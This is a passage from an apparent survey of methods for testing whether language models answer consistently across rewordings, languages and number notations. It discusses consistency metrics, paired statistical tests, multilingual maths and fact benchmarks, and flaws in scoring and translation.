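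All 50 theorems are true, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. To check for this bias, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false counterpart to each one, for instance by dropping a condition. Always answering "true" would average 50% accuracy across the true and false statements, whereas Sonnet reached 93.2% and Haiku 89.3%.

### How errors compound

A difference of 10 points in accuracy went with a difference of 32 points in full consistency. Much of this is arithmetic. Suppose a model has probability p of being right in each form, and its successes in different forms are independent. The chance of being right in two forms is p × p, and in k forms it is

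full consistency = pᵏ

With six forms, an accuracy of 0.86 gives a score of about 0.40, and an accuracy of 0.964 gives about 0.80. The ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a 40-point difference in score, even if neither model is more sensitive to wording than its accuracy implies.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy to the sixth power | Observed full consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 80% | 82% |
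| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 66% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 65% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% |

Compounding can badly distort a comparison between single-axis tests and crossed designs. If accuracy is 95% on each form and successes are independent, a test in three languages gives a full-consistency rate of 86%. Combining three languages with three notations and three layouts makes 27 forms, and the rate falls to 25%. The crossed test would seem to reveal far more inconsistency even if notation and layout had no effect. A fair comparison needs the same number of forms in both tests.

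Most of the observed rates are higher than the sixth power of accuracy. To examine this excess, Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong marks at random among all its statements, 10,000 times, and recalculated full consistency. Shuffling produced a spread of 40.3 points between models, more than the 32 observed. The real rates averaged about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones, and the difference was statistically significant for 6 of the 8 models in this analysis. Thomas and Thomas conclude that failures cluster within theorems, so a model that fails one rewording of a theorem is unusually likely to fail another.

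This is correct, but theorems of unequal difficulty would produce the same excess. If item i has the same success probability pᵢ in each of its k forms, full consistency is the average of the pᵢᵏ, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*. That average is higher than the k-th power of the average accuracy unless all items have the same success probability, in which case the two are equal. Suppose Haiku had a 97% chance on every form of half the theorems and a 75% chance on every form of the rest. Its accuracy would be 86% and its full consistency (0.97⁶ + 0.75⁶)/2, or 51%, close to the observed 50%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives a general formula for success rates that follow a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

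Shuffling marks between theorems also removes any differences in difficulty, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. For a given accuracy and number of forms, a larger excess means that a model is more consistent, not that it is more sensitive to wording. If wording never mattered, Haiku would get each theorem right in every form or wrong in every form, and its full consistency would equal its accuracy of 86%.

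Average accuracy therefore doesn't determine full consistency. Faghih and colleagues found that the average accuracies of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B across rewordings of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, differed by at most 0.1 points. But LLaMA-3 scored 10.0 points higher on getting all five wordings of a question right, and 9.3 points lower on getting at least one right. LLaMA-3 would suit a system that acts on every answer unchecked, while LLaMA-3.1 would suit one that can detect failures and try again.

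### The Conditional Inconsistency Rate

Thomas and Thomas wanted a measure that does not simply restate accuracy. Their Conditional Inconsistency Rate is the share of theorems a model gets right in canonical form but wrong in at least one rewording. For the strictest comparison, they used only the 43 theorems that every model got right in canonical form. The rate was 4.7% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% (18 theorems) for Haiku. On the 84 shared theorems in the larger set, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%.

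The objection from pᵏ still holds after conditioning in this way, contrary to their argument, because the rate still grows with the number of rewordings. If each rewording of a known theorem has an independent 5% chance of failing, the rate is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one rewording, 26% for six and 46% for twelve. The models' accuracy on the shared theorems also still ranged from 87% to 97%. Six independent rewordings at those accuracies would give rates of about 57% and 17%, a spread of 40 points, compared with the 37 observed.

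Under this measure, one right answer also counts as evidence that a model knows a theorem, although a model that guessed would be right half the time. The difference between Haiku and DeepSeek V3 is large enough to be real, but the rates are hard to interpret without knowing the number of rewordings. The average failure rate per rewording would be easier to compare across studies.

A conference abstract for *FormInv* calls the rate "largely orthogonal to accuracy". The full paper rightly drops this claim, since more accurate models tended to have lower rates (correlation −0.57).

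### Faulty rewordings

To find errors in the rewordings themselves, Thomas and Thomas flagged any that at least six of the nine models failed after passing the canonical statement. Two people then examined 15 rewordings with changed connectives and found that 7 (47%) were wrong. One turned a theorem that holds in only one direction into the claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part. That claim is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1, so the models that answered "false" were right. Without the faulty items, the failure rate for connectives fell from 22.2% to about 11%.

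They applied the same idea to MathCheck, a published benchmark of reworded maths problems, flagging any rewording that at least three of four models failed. This flagged 4 of 129 groups. In one, the rewording changed half an hour to 30 minutes, and the models answered in minutes (2,100), while the answer key was in hours (35).

Removing the four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, which shows more about how fragile the ranking was than about GPT-4o. The percentages imply that on the remaining 125 groups Haiku had 121 fully right, DeepSeek V3 120 and GPT-4o 119, so the new order depends on one or two items. The rule also favours the majority, because discarding whatever most models fail always removes a success from any model that passed. GPT-4o had given the expected answer on three of the four groups. If three models share a real weakness, the rule will remove the evidence of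 it.

The rule also misses errors. Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 MathCheck groups by hand and found four other doubtful rewordings, including "four times more than" for "four times as old as". The rule had not flagged them because the models still gave the answer in the key. Disagreement between models is an easy way to find rewordings that a person should check, but it can't replace checking by hand.

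Even rare rewording errors add up across an equivalence set. If 2% of rewordings are faulty and each item has seven, about 13% of items contain at least one faulty rewording, which would lower a perfect model's full-consistency rate to about 87%. Tran used another language model to judge whether edits preserved meaning. Formatting and padding edits always passed, while word-level edits passed 74% of the time. Scoring software can also create false inconsistencies. Atta-Duncan found scoring software rejecting valid scientific notation, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports software accepting only one exact phrasing of the answer.

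### Paired tests

When a model answers the same items in two forms, a tester should compare the results item by item. McNemar's test uses only the items that the model gets right in one form and wrong in the other, where b is the number it gets right only in the first form and c is the number it gets right only in the second. If neither form is harder, each of these items is equally likely to count toward b or c, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as b = 9 and c = 1 is 22/1,024, or about 2%. With five or fewer such items, even a completely one-sided split has a probability above 6%, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

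Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. Wang calculates that for two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a difference must be at least 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test. The threshold falls to 8 points in a paired test, and to 2 to 4 points in one that averages over repeated runs. Pairing should also help in comparisons between forms. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test, a paired test, to compare results for the same prompts in Chinese and English.

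For more than two forms there is Cochran's Q. Put the items in rows and the k forms in columns, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If Cⱼ are the column totals, Rᵢ the row totals and N the grand total, then

Q = (k − 1)(k ΣCⱼ² − N²) / (kN − ΣRᵢ²)

A large Q means the column totals differ more than chance would explain. With two forms, Q reduces to McNemar's (b − c)²/(b + c). *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts on the same documents, using Q for the overall comparison and McNemar's test for each pair.

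Both tests check whether the forms are equally hard, so neither measures invariance, although Thomas and Thomas describe them as tests of whether the Invariance Gap is zero. Mistral's results changed on 86 problems, 44 in one direction and 42 in the other. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.91 for these counts, which is no evidence that either notation is harder.

Thomas and Thomas also propose calculating Q for each theorem separately. With one answer per rewording, the table for a theorem has a single row, so Q equals k − 1 for any mixture of right and wrong answers. The calculation would be informative only with several runs of each rewording.

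Both tests assume that the items are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had five pairs of runs for each task, so it also reports how many whole tasks improved or got worse. Studies with several rewordings per item should do the same. They should also correct for the number of tests, because ten independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Atta-Duncan applied Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds, to the five changes of notation on each system. Mixed-effects models, which estimate the difficulty of each item along with the effect of the form, can handle more complicated designs.

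### Repeated runs as the baseline

If a model answers each form of an item only once, no paired test can tell whether a difference on that item comes from the form or from sampling noise. Evaluators can separate the two by also running the identical prompt several times and checking whether changing the form causes more disagreement than repetition does.

Faghih and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, using seven wordings of each question and running each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness differed more often between two wordings than between two runs of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of comparisons between runs of the same wording and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings, so about 11 percentage points of the difference came from the wording.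 The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on a factual test where it got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for a difference.

They also compared five wordings with five runs of one wording. The share of questions with all five answers right was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower for the different wordings. Repeated runs of one wording are the best baseline for a full-consistency rate because both conditions use the same questions and the same number of attempts. This baseline accounts for both compounding and unequal difficulty without assuming that successes are independent.

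The baseline is still needed at temperature zero. When Faghih and colleagues repeated a whole maths benchmark at that setting, 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed. Each question had about seven wordings, so the share of questions whose average score changed was much higher, at 5.5% to 11.6%. Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts, too few to show how many of Mistral's 86 changed problems were due to notation.

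Thomas and Thomas have better evidence on this point. They ran each statement eight times at a temperature of 0.7 and called a failure systematic if the model was right in at most a quarter of the runs. Haiku had at least one systematic failure on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, and at least one failure of any kind on 37.5%. For Sonnet the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. So most failures were reproducible, although the rates still depend on the number of rewordings.

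Testers should run the repeats under the same conditions as the different forms. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. Testers should therefore keep the software fixed. Batching can also alter answers, so they should mix the repeats and the other forms in random order.

### What a report should state

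- The number of forms per item, and the accuracy in each form.
- The full-consistency rate, the pairwise agreement, and the share of items with the same wrong answer in every form.
- For each change of form, how many items went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.
- The same measures for an equal number of repeated runs of the canonical form, with the temperature and software.
- Who or what wrote each form, who checked its content, and how many faulty forms they found.
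- How the scoring software handled answers it could not read.
- For any comparison between axes, results with the same number of forms on each.

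## Experiments that change only the language

Researchers usually test invariance across languages by translating one set of questions into several languages, checking the translations and comparing a model's answers question by question. A typical example is MGSM, a set of 250 primary-school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Because the problems are the same in every language, harder arithmetic cannot explain a lower score in Swahili, but a bad translation or software that extracts the answer incorrectly could.

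Facts and reasoning need separate treatment. A model that has seen the opening date of a small museum in Turin only in Italian text may be able to give the year in Italian but not in Korean. The sum of 17 and 25 is the same in every language, so a model that adds them correctly in English but wrongly in Korean must have had trouble reading the question, working in Korean or writing the answer.

### Recalling the same fact

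An early study, by Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used about 6,800 fill-in-the-blank queries in 17 languages. Each query had about ten candidate answers. For "Steve Jobs worked for …", they included Apple, Nintendo and Berlin. The model ranks the candidates by probability, and a measure called RankC compares the rankings in two languages. For a query with N candidates,

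consistency = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_N P_N

where Pⱼ is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The weights wⱼ are proportional to e^(−j) and add up to 1, so the top of the list counts most. Suppose the order is Apple, Google, Nintendo in English and Google, Apple, Nintendo in French. Then P₁ is 0, and P₂ and P₃ are both 1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives a score of 0.33. RankC is the average over all queries.

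Like pairwise agreement, RankC gives credit for a shared wrong answer. Unrelated rankings also score above zero, because both rankings always contain the same candidates. With ten candidates, they would score about 16% on average. Qi and colleagues found an average not far above this, 25%, for BLOOM-3b, the least consistent of their three main models.

Agreement was higher between related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian. Model size hardly mattered: a fivefold increase within the BLOOM family raised average RankC by only about 2 points. These were small models by current standards, with at most 3 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. (The "3b" in the name gives the number of parameters in billions.)

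Names may cause part of the problem. A model that gets a question in Japanese about フランス has to recognise this as France before it can use what it learned from English text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested this idea on 2,619 facts in 17 languages with 12 open models. For each pair of languages, a model answered the question in both and translated the two names in the fact, such as France and Paris, in both directions. Liu and colleagues called a fact aligned if at least one of these four translations was right.

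When no translation was right, the model answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time, compared with 35% across all facts for the smallest Gemma model and 64% for the largest. So models seldom recall a fact consistently if they cannot match its names. This is partly a result of the design, since a model that cannot write "Paris" in Korean will fail both the translation and the question. Matching names is also far from enough to make answers consistent. Gemma 12B aligned more than 99% of the facts, so nearly all of its inconsistent answers must have come from another cause, or from a weakness in name-matching too slight for this lenient criterion to detect.

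An intervention by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence of cause than these correlations. They added the English name to each question, as in フランス (France). Among facts that a model got right in at least one of two languages, the share it got right in both rose from 39% to 55% for OLMo 13B, whose training text was mainly English, and from 78% to 83% for Gemma 12B. The English name does not contain the answer, so in many of these cases the model probably had the fact but failed to connect the question to it.

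*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) supports this interpretation. Going through other languages helped models recall facts, even when Wikipedia covered those facts in the language of the question. A wrong answer in one language is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the fact in that language.

### How much knowledge crosses over

To measure transfer between languages, researchers need facts that a model could have learned in only one of them. *ECLeKTic* (2025) takes questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and tests models on them in that language and eleven others. When the closed models of early 2025 answered a question correctly in the original language, they also answered it correctly in the other languages more than 60% of the time. However, a fact missing from the Korean Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere on the Korean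 web.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this problem by controlling the training text so that it contains nothing in Persian about the people and things in the questions. Some of what the model knew in English carried over to Persian, but most did not. The model answered 39.9% of the Persian questions correctly when it knew the fact in English and 24.4% when it did not. The second figure is slightly below the test's 26% floor, so it is no better than guessing.

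Sampling noise also makes a transfer score of 60% look worse than it is. A model has no language gap if its chance of answering each question correctly is the same in two languages. But if these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and testers ask each question once per language, on average only two-thirds of its right answers in the first language will also be right in the second.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, therefore ran every question ten times. If s is the share of right answers in the source language and t the share in the other languages, they fit the line

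t = m × s

and call the slope m the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score. It should be 1 for perfect transfer. (In the imaginary example it would come out at about 0.95, because ten runs still leave some noise in s.) On the ECLeKTic questions, the older transfer score rose from 53.5% for GPT-OSS 20B to 61% for GPT-OSS 120B, while the slope was about 0.82 for both. The larger model knew more in the source language but did not carry over a larger proportion of it.

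The accuracy gap between languages can widen even as the slope improves. On a multiple-choice exam, the gap between English and other languages grew from 2.7 points for Gemma 3 1B to 6.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, while the slope rose from 0.58 to 0.77. The 1B model had the smaller gap because its accuracy in English was so low.

Some of the variation across languages would appear even if testers only reworded the question within one language. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola gave 11 open models three rewordings of 1,000 factual questions in each of six languages. They used software to score how similar each model's answers were in meaning. For eight of the models, answers pooled across languages were less similar than answers within any single language. Qwen3 235B's answers, for example, scored 46 when pooled and between 51 and 55 within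 single languages. By this measure, changing the language added modestly to the variation that rewording produced. This may be an overestimate, because the software may rate an English and a Chinese answer as less similar than two English answers with the same content.

### When the test is at fault

GPT-5 scored 97.6% on MGSM in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French. The low French score is odd because the web has far more French than Swahili. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that most of the gap came from flaws in the test. For example, a French answer may give two thousand as 2.000, which the scoring software read as 2. Allowing for French number formats raised GPT-5's score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. After both corrections, the gap between English and French was 1.2 points, or three questions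 out of 250.

Some of the faulty translations changed the problem. The English version of one question asked how many girls were *not* in the scouts, and the German version asked how many were. In another, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became one that cost "5 times less". On the Bengali questions, Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali digits, which the software did not convert. Its score on these questions rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after all the corrections.

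Peter and colleagues looked for errors in the questions that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these questions again, and if models still could not solve one, they repeated the process or rephrased the question. Like the majority rule that Thomas and Thomas used, this method can hide a genuine weakness and miss errors. One German question had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", but most models guessed what it meant and answered correctly. Some gaps remained on the corrected test, where GPT-OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

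### Multilingual GSM-Symbolic

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of reasoning across languages. It starts from 100 templates for maths problems in English. Each template has a formula for the answer and blanks for details such as names and numbers. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models, bringing the total to 15 languages, including Icelandic and Marathi. Filling in each template 20 times per language produced 30,000 problems.

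The researchers ran 46 configurations of open models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. They then fitted a mixed-effects model to separate the average effects of measured features from the peculiarities of particular problems, languages and models. If π is the probability of a right answer, then, leaving out some smaller terms,

log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁ size + β₂ resources + β₃ reasoning + β₄ distance + u(family) + u(model) + u(variant) + u(template) + u(language) + u(model × language)

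The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *Resources* is the number of pages in the language in Common Crawl, and *distance* is how far its grammar is from English on 103 features such as word order. Resources, distance and size are all in standard deviations, and resources and size are on logarithmic scales. Each u adjusts for one particular family, template and so on. For example, if a problem about dice is hard for every model in every language, its template term accounts for that difficulty. The last term accounts for a model doing unusually well or badly in one language, given the model's general ability and the language's general difficulty.

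| Feature | Coefficient | Change it stands for | Effect on a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.77 | 3.6 times as many parameters | Rises to 85% |
| Language resources | 0.77 | 7.3 times as many web pages | Rises to 68% |
| Reasoning | 0.67 | Reasoning mode on | Rises to 66% |
| Typological distance | −0.25 | One standard deviation further from English | Falls to 44% |

The advantage of a well-resourced language was smaller for large models and for models with reasoning turned on. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that scores 98% in English has little room to improve. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only the 20 configurations that scored below 90% in English, the interaction between size and resources shrank from −0.27 to −0.19 but remained clear. Larger size did not reduce the effect of typological distance.

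They also express the performance lost in a language as an equivalent reduction in model size, and estimate that a 32B model in Marathi performs like a 10B model in English. Their raw scores suggest that the reduction is larger in some model families. Gemma 3 27B scored 86.7% in Marathi, about the same as Gemma 3 4B in English. Qwen2.5 32B scored 72.0% in Marathi, less than the 81.5% that Qwen2.5 3B scored in English.

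Resources and distance together explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the model-by-language variation, so they predict a language's average difficulty much better than they predict which models will struggle with it. The strangest case was Apertus 70B, which scored 23% in English, although the formula predicted 75%, and averaged 59% in the other languages.

Fifteen languages are a small sample for estimating the 92%, but predictions for languages left out of the fit were fairly accurate. The average error for a given model was 6.0 points, and testing ten templates in the new language reduced it to 4.2 points. Testing only one or two made the predictions worse, so a developer quickly checking a new language should use at least ten.

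### Tokens, units and boxes

Several other things change along with the language, and Enevoldsen and colleagues checked some of them.

Languages that are grammatically far from English also tend to need more tokens for the same text (correlation 0.8), so the coefficient for distance may reflect token counts as much as grammar. A model that split a language into more tokens than other models did was not clearly worse at it, which is some evidence against token counts having a large effect.

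The translators also localised currencies, units and cultural references, so the versions share the same calculation steps but have different truth conditions. To see whether units mattered, the researchers made a metric version of the English problems. Average scores on the original and metric versions were equivalent to within 1 point. In Icelandic, scores on raw machine translations and on translations corrected by native speakers were not equivalent within the same margin, so human checking made a difference.

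Answer format is a more serious problem. Models were prompted to put the final number in a box with a typesetting command, and the software marked any answer it could not read as wrong. They did so in 94.5% of German replies but only 77.1% of Marathi replies. Some of the gap in scores between these languages may therefore come from correct answers that were not boxed.

Missing boxes can't explain the whole effect of language resources. Enevoldsen and colleagues also searched the replies, with or without a box, for the numbers that each solution needs and for the results of its intermediate steps. The coefficient for language resources was 0.32 for the starting numbers, 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer. Models therefore do worse in low-resource languages before they reach the box. The increase from 0.45 to 0.77 could be due to mistakes in the last steps, missing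 boxes or both.

### New numbers are not new notation

The templates in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic change a problem's quantities rather than its notation, so they do not test the symbolic axis, despite the name. If Sally buys 2 red apples and 3 green ones, the right answer is 5. Changing the numbers to 7 and 4 makes it 11, so the two versions belong to different equivalence sets. A change of notation would keep the quantities, for example by writing 2 + 3. The new numbers are meant to stop a model from repeating an answer it memorised from a published benchmark.

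Enevoldsen and colleagues found that replacing the numbers in the original problems lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. The drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian, but it was unrelated to how well resourced the language was.

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026), which used 225 problems in nine languages, reports instead that changing the numbers in a problem lowers scores more in low-resource languages. GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, lost 3 points in English and 11 in Yoruba. But the paper reaches this conclusion after setting aside the two models with the largest drops, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost about 16 points in both languages. The choice of languages may explain some of the disagreement, since *MGSM-Pro* includes Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic and Twi, which have far less text online than most of the 15 languages in the other study.

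*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) introduces a similar test, CL-GSM Symbolic, with 100 templates in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. It also translates a test of whether models follow instructions. Across English, French and Spanish, Qwen3 8B's best and worst scores differed by 14.4 points on MGSM, 8.6 on CL-GSM Symbolic and 31 on the instruction test. Errors in MGSM's French probably inflate the MGSM difference. The result on the instruction test suggests that a small gap in arithmetic is a poor predictor of how well a model will follow French or Spanish instructions.

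Some instructions cannot be translated into every language. Ojewale and colleagues had to remove prompts about upper and lower case because the Arabic and Hindi scripts have no capital letters.

### Does the reasoning agree as well?

Many recent models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Even when the final answers agree, the traces may not. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the traces of eight open models.

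A reasoning model may not reason in the language of the question, even when told to. When R1-Llama-70B was told to think in Yoruba, only 9% of its reasoning was in Yoruba. Starting its reasoning with a Yoruba sentence raised this to 94%, but accuracy on exam questions fell from 40% to 36%. For the smaller R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell from 26% to 8%. If a test asks a reasoning model the same questions in English and Yoruba, the model may reason in English both times, so the test may overstate how well it can work in Yoruba.

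Zhao and colleagues then swapped traces between languages. They gave R1-Qwen-14B a maths question in one language with the trace it had written for the same question in another, and asked for the final answer. The model answered 40% of Chinese questions correctly when given Telugu traces, and 87% of Telugu questions correctly when given Chinese traces. So accuracy depended much more on which trace the model was given than on the language of the question.

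However, a complete trace usually contains the answer, and the model may copy it. To test this, the researchers changed one number in the last sentence of each trace. R1-Qwen-32B then gave the wrong number as its answer 12% of the time in English and between 40% and 61% of the time in the ten other languages. The swaps are good evidence that the Telugu traces were worse than the Chinese ones, but weaker evidence about whether two correct traces follow the same steps, because nobody compared the steps directly.

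Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models make better use of a trace when it is in English, even if its content is the same. The evidence for this is mixed. Translating the Swahili traces into English before the swap raised accuracy slightly, but translating the Telugu traces lowered it.

### How large the gaps are now

| Test | Model | English | Lowest-scoring language | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
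| Corrected MGSM | GPT-5 | 99.6% | 98.4% (French and Swahili) | 1.2 |
| Corrected MGSM | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.6% | 98.0% (Thai) | 1.6 |
| Multilingual GSM-Symbolic | Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning | 98.0% | 90.2% (Marathi) | 7.8 |
| MGSM-Pro with new numbers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 55.7% (Twi) | 25.0 |
| MGSM-Pro with new numbers | Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.6% | 45.9% (Twi) | 45.7 |

The strongest models have almost closed the gap in simple arithmetic between the languages MGSM covers. Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and judged transfer between languages nearly solved on both the corrected MGSM and a multiple-choice exam in 29 languages. They did not extend that judgement to facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia.

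The Twi results are from 2025 models, and newer models may do better. But MGSM does not include Twi, so a model could score 99% in every MGSM language and still fail half the problems in Twi.

### What a change of language can reveal

A language-only test with good translations and repeated runs can show that a model loses knowledge or skill when the language changes. These tests do not measure how the model would handle an equation or a JSON record, because every question is a paragraph of prose. Researchers also cannot infer the cause of a gap between languages from the scores, because missing knowledge, an unrecognised name and a misplaced answer all lower the score in the same way.

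Changing the language in these tests also unintentionally changed the notation or format of models' answers, as with the French 2.000, the Bengali digits and the Marathi answers outside their boxes. A language-only test cannot show whether a strict answer format lowers a model's score more in Marathi than in German. To find out, testers would have to run both languages with and without the box, and have a person or a more flexible program mark the replies. If dropping the box raised the Marathi score more than the German one, language and format would have a joint effect that a test varying only one of them could not measure.

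## Experiments that change only the notation

Some changes of notation are easier to check than any translation, because we can use arithmetic to confirm that two quantities are equal. Testers who use only exact equalities can therefore avoid wrongly treating different inputs as equivalent, an error that exaggerated some of the gaps between languages.

### One quantity written several ways

Atta-Duncan wrote a program that generated 3,600 word problems from six templates, such as adding two volumes or taking a fraction of a tank's capacity. It computed every answer exactly, as a ratio of whole numbers. It then rewrote the quantities in five ways, 1,000 times each, which brought the total to 8,600 prompts.

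In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards that are each 3.3 metres long, and the model has to give their total length in metres. An experimenter can write the length of each board as 33/10 metres or 330 centimetres, or the number of boards as "eleven", without changing the answer of 36.3 metres.

The study tested five systems that anyone can download: Qwen3.5 4B, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5 9B, GPT-OSS 20B and Mistral Small 4.

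| Rewriting | Example | Accuracy after rewriting | Largest loss for any system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number words | 12 and twelve | 99.7–100% | 0.3 points |
| Percentages | 25% and 0.25 | 91.4–98.8% | 1.4 points |
| Fractions | 0.5 and 1/2 | 87.4–99.5% | 9.3 points |
| Scientific notation | 8230 and 8.23 × 10³ | 88.6–99.6% | 11.3 points |
| Units | 2 m and 200 cm | 69.9–99.9% | 28.1 points |

The systems got 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems right in canonical form, and 84.8% to 98.1% right in all their forms. They almost never gave the same wrong answer in every form of a problem. Each extra form adds a chance of error, but this explains only part of the drop, because a problem had just 2.4 forms on average. If Mistral's errors had been independent and equally common in every form, its canonical accuracy of 96.9% implies that it would have got about 93% of the problems right in all their forms,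 rather than the observed 84.8%.

### Misread answers and wrong answers

These are Atta-Duncan's corrected figures. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit, and a parser extracted the number. The parser accepted 14940 and the computer form 1.494e4, but not 1.494 × 10^4, the form most textbooks would use. Systems that received a problem in scientific notation often replied in the same notation, so their scores collapsed. With this parser, Mistral scored 0.5% on these problems and GPT-OSS 1.7%.

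Atta-Duncan then added a few fixed rules for cleaning up replies, mainly one that converts "× 10^k" into the computer form. This raised Mistral's score on the same replies to 99.6% and GPT-OSS's to 98.8%. Without the correction, the study would have reported full-consistency rates of 57% to 79%, which would have suggested that models cannot handle scientific notation.

The two Qwen3.5 9B versions still scored only about 90% on scientific notation. Most of their remaining failures were replies that reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. At least 98.6% of the finished replies were right, although the unfinished ones may have been on harder problems. Scientific notation more than doubled the length of the models' typical reply, so a limit that was more than enough for ordinary numbers became too low.

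Mistral made real errors with units. It got only 69.9% of the converted problems right, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In the problem about the carpenter's boards, it correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres but then gave the answer as "3630 meters". The parser read this without difficulty, as would most software that checks only for a number and a unit.

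Mistral could convert units in some settings. It scored 98.0% when adding volumes but 44.3% on repeated lengths like the boards. It ran with its reasoning mode off, and a typical reply to a converted problem was 11 tokens long, which leaves almost no room for a conversion step. Letting it write out its working might remove many of these errors, but the study did not test this.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

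If a model's answer changes with the notation, the change might warn users that the answer is unreliable. Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 problems by asking for three answers to each, either in three notations or in three English wordings, and taking the majority answer. Atta-Duncan flagged a problem whenever the three answers were not all the same.

Different notations raised 122 flags in 1,200 trials, but only one flagged majority answer was wrong. Different wordings raised 15 flags. Notation therefore produced many more false alarms without catching noticeably more errors. This result was nearly inevitable, because the majority answers were almost always right and there were few errors to catch. The test shows that disagreement is a poor sign of error on easy problems, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on problems that models often get wrong.

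### Digits and separators

Many scripts have their own digits. In Devanagari, which is used for Hindi, 1729 is १७२९. Tests such as MGSM use the digits 0–9 in their questions in every language, so they do not measure whether a model can calculate with other digits.

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 sums in 20 other scripts. Accuracy fell by 66% to 87% on average for the four large models they studied most closely: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Yet these models could mostly read the digits. For 18 of the 20 scripts, for example, Claude correctly converted all 30 test numbers into ordinary digits.

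The sums were a harder test than the conversions because the prompt required a model to read unfamiliar digits, calculate without showing its working and write the answer in the same digits. Asking for the answer in ordinary digits would have helped to show which step failed.

The language around the digits also affected accuracy. At first the prompts were in English apart from the digits, with words such as "divided by" between the numbers. Translating those words into a language that uses the digits' script raised accuracy, and adding a key to the digits raised it further. In Reddy and colleagues' statistical model, the best prompt would raise a 50% chance of success to 64%, while changing ordinary digits to Devanagari would lower a 50% chance to 12%, so better prompts recover only part of the loss. Still, the results are evidence that how much an unfamiliar script lowers accuracy depends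 partly on the language around it.

They also kept the ordinary digits and changed only the separators. The American 922,436.38 + 4,359 becomes 922.436,38 + 4.359 in much of Europe. On its own, 4.359 could be a little over four, and only the first number shows that the period separates thousands. When the models could answer in any format, most handled the other conventions nearly as well as plain numbers. Accuracy fell when the models had to answer in the format of the question, but including two worked examples in the prompt recovered much of the loss.

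Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and did badly whenever numbers had separators. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its vocabulary makes every digit a separate token. That can't be the main reason, since Qwen3 4B also splits numbers into single digits and had the highest peak accuracy of the small models.

### When a new notation means more work

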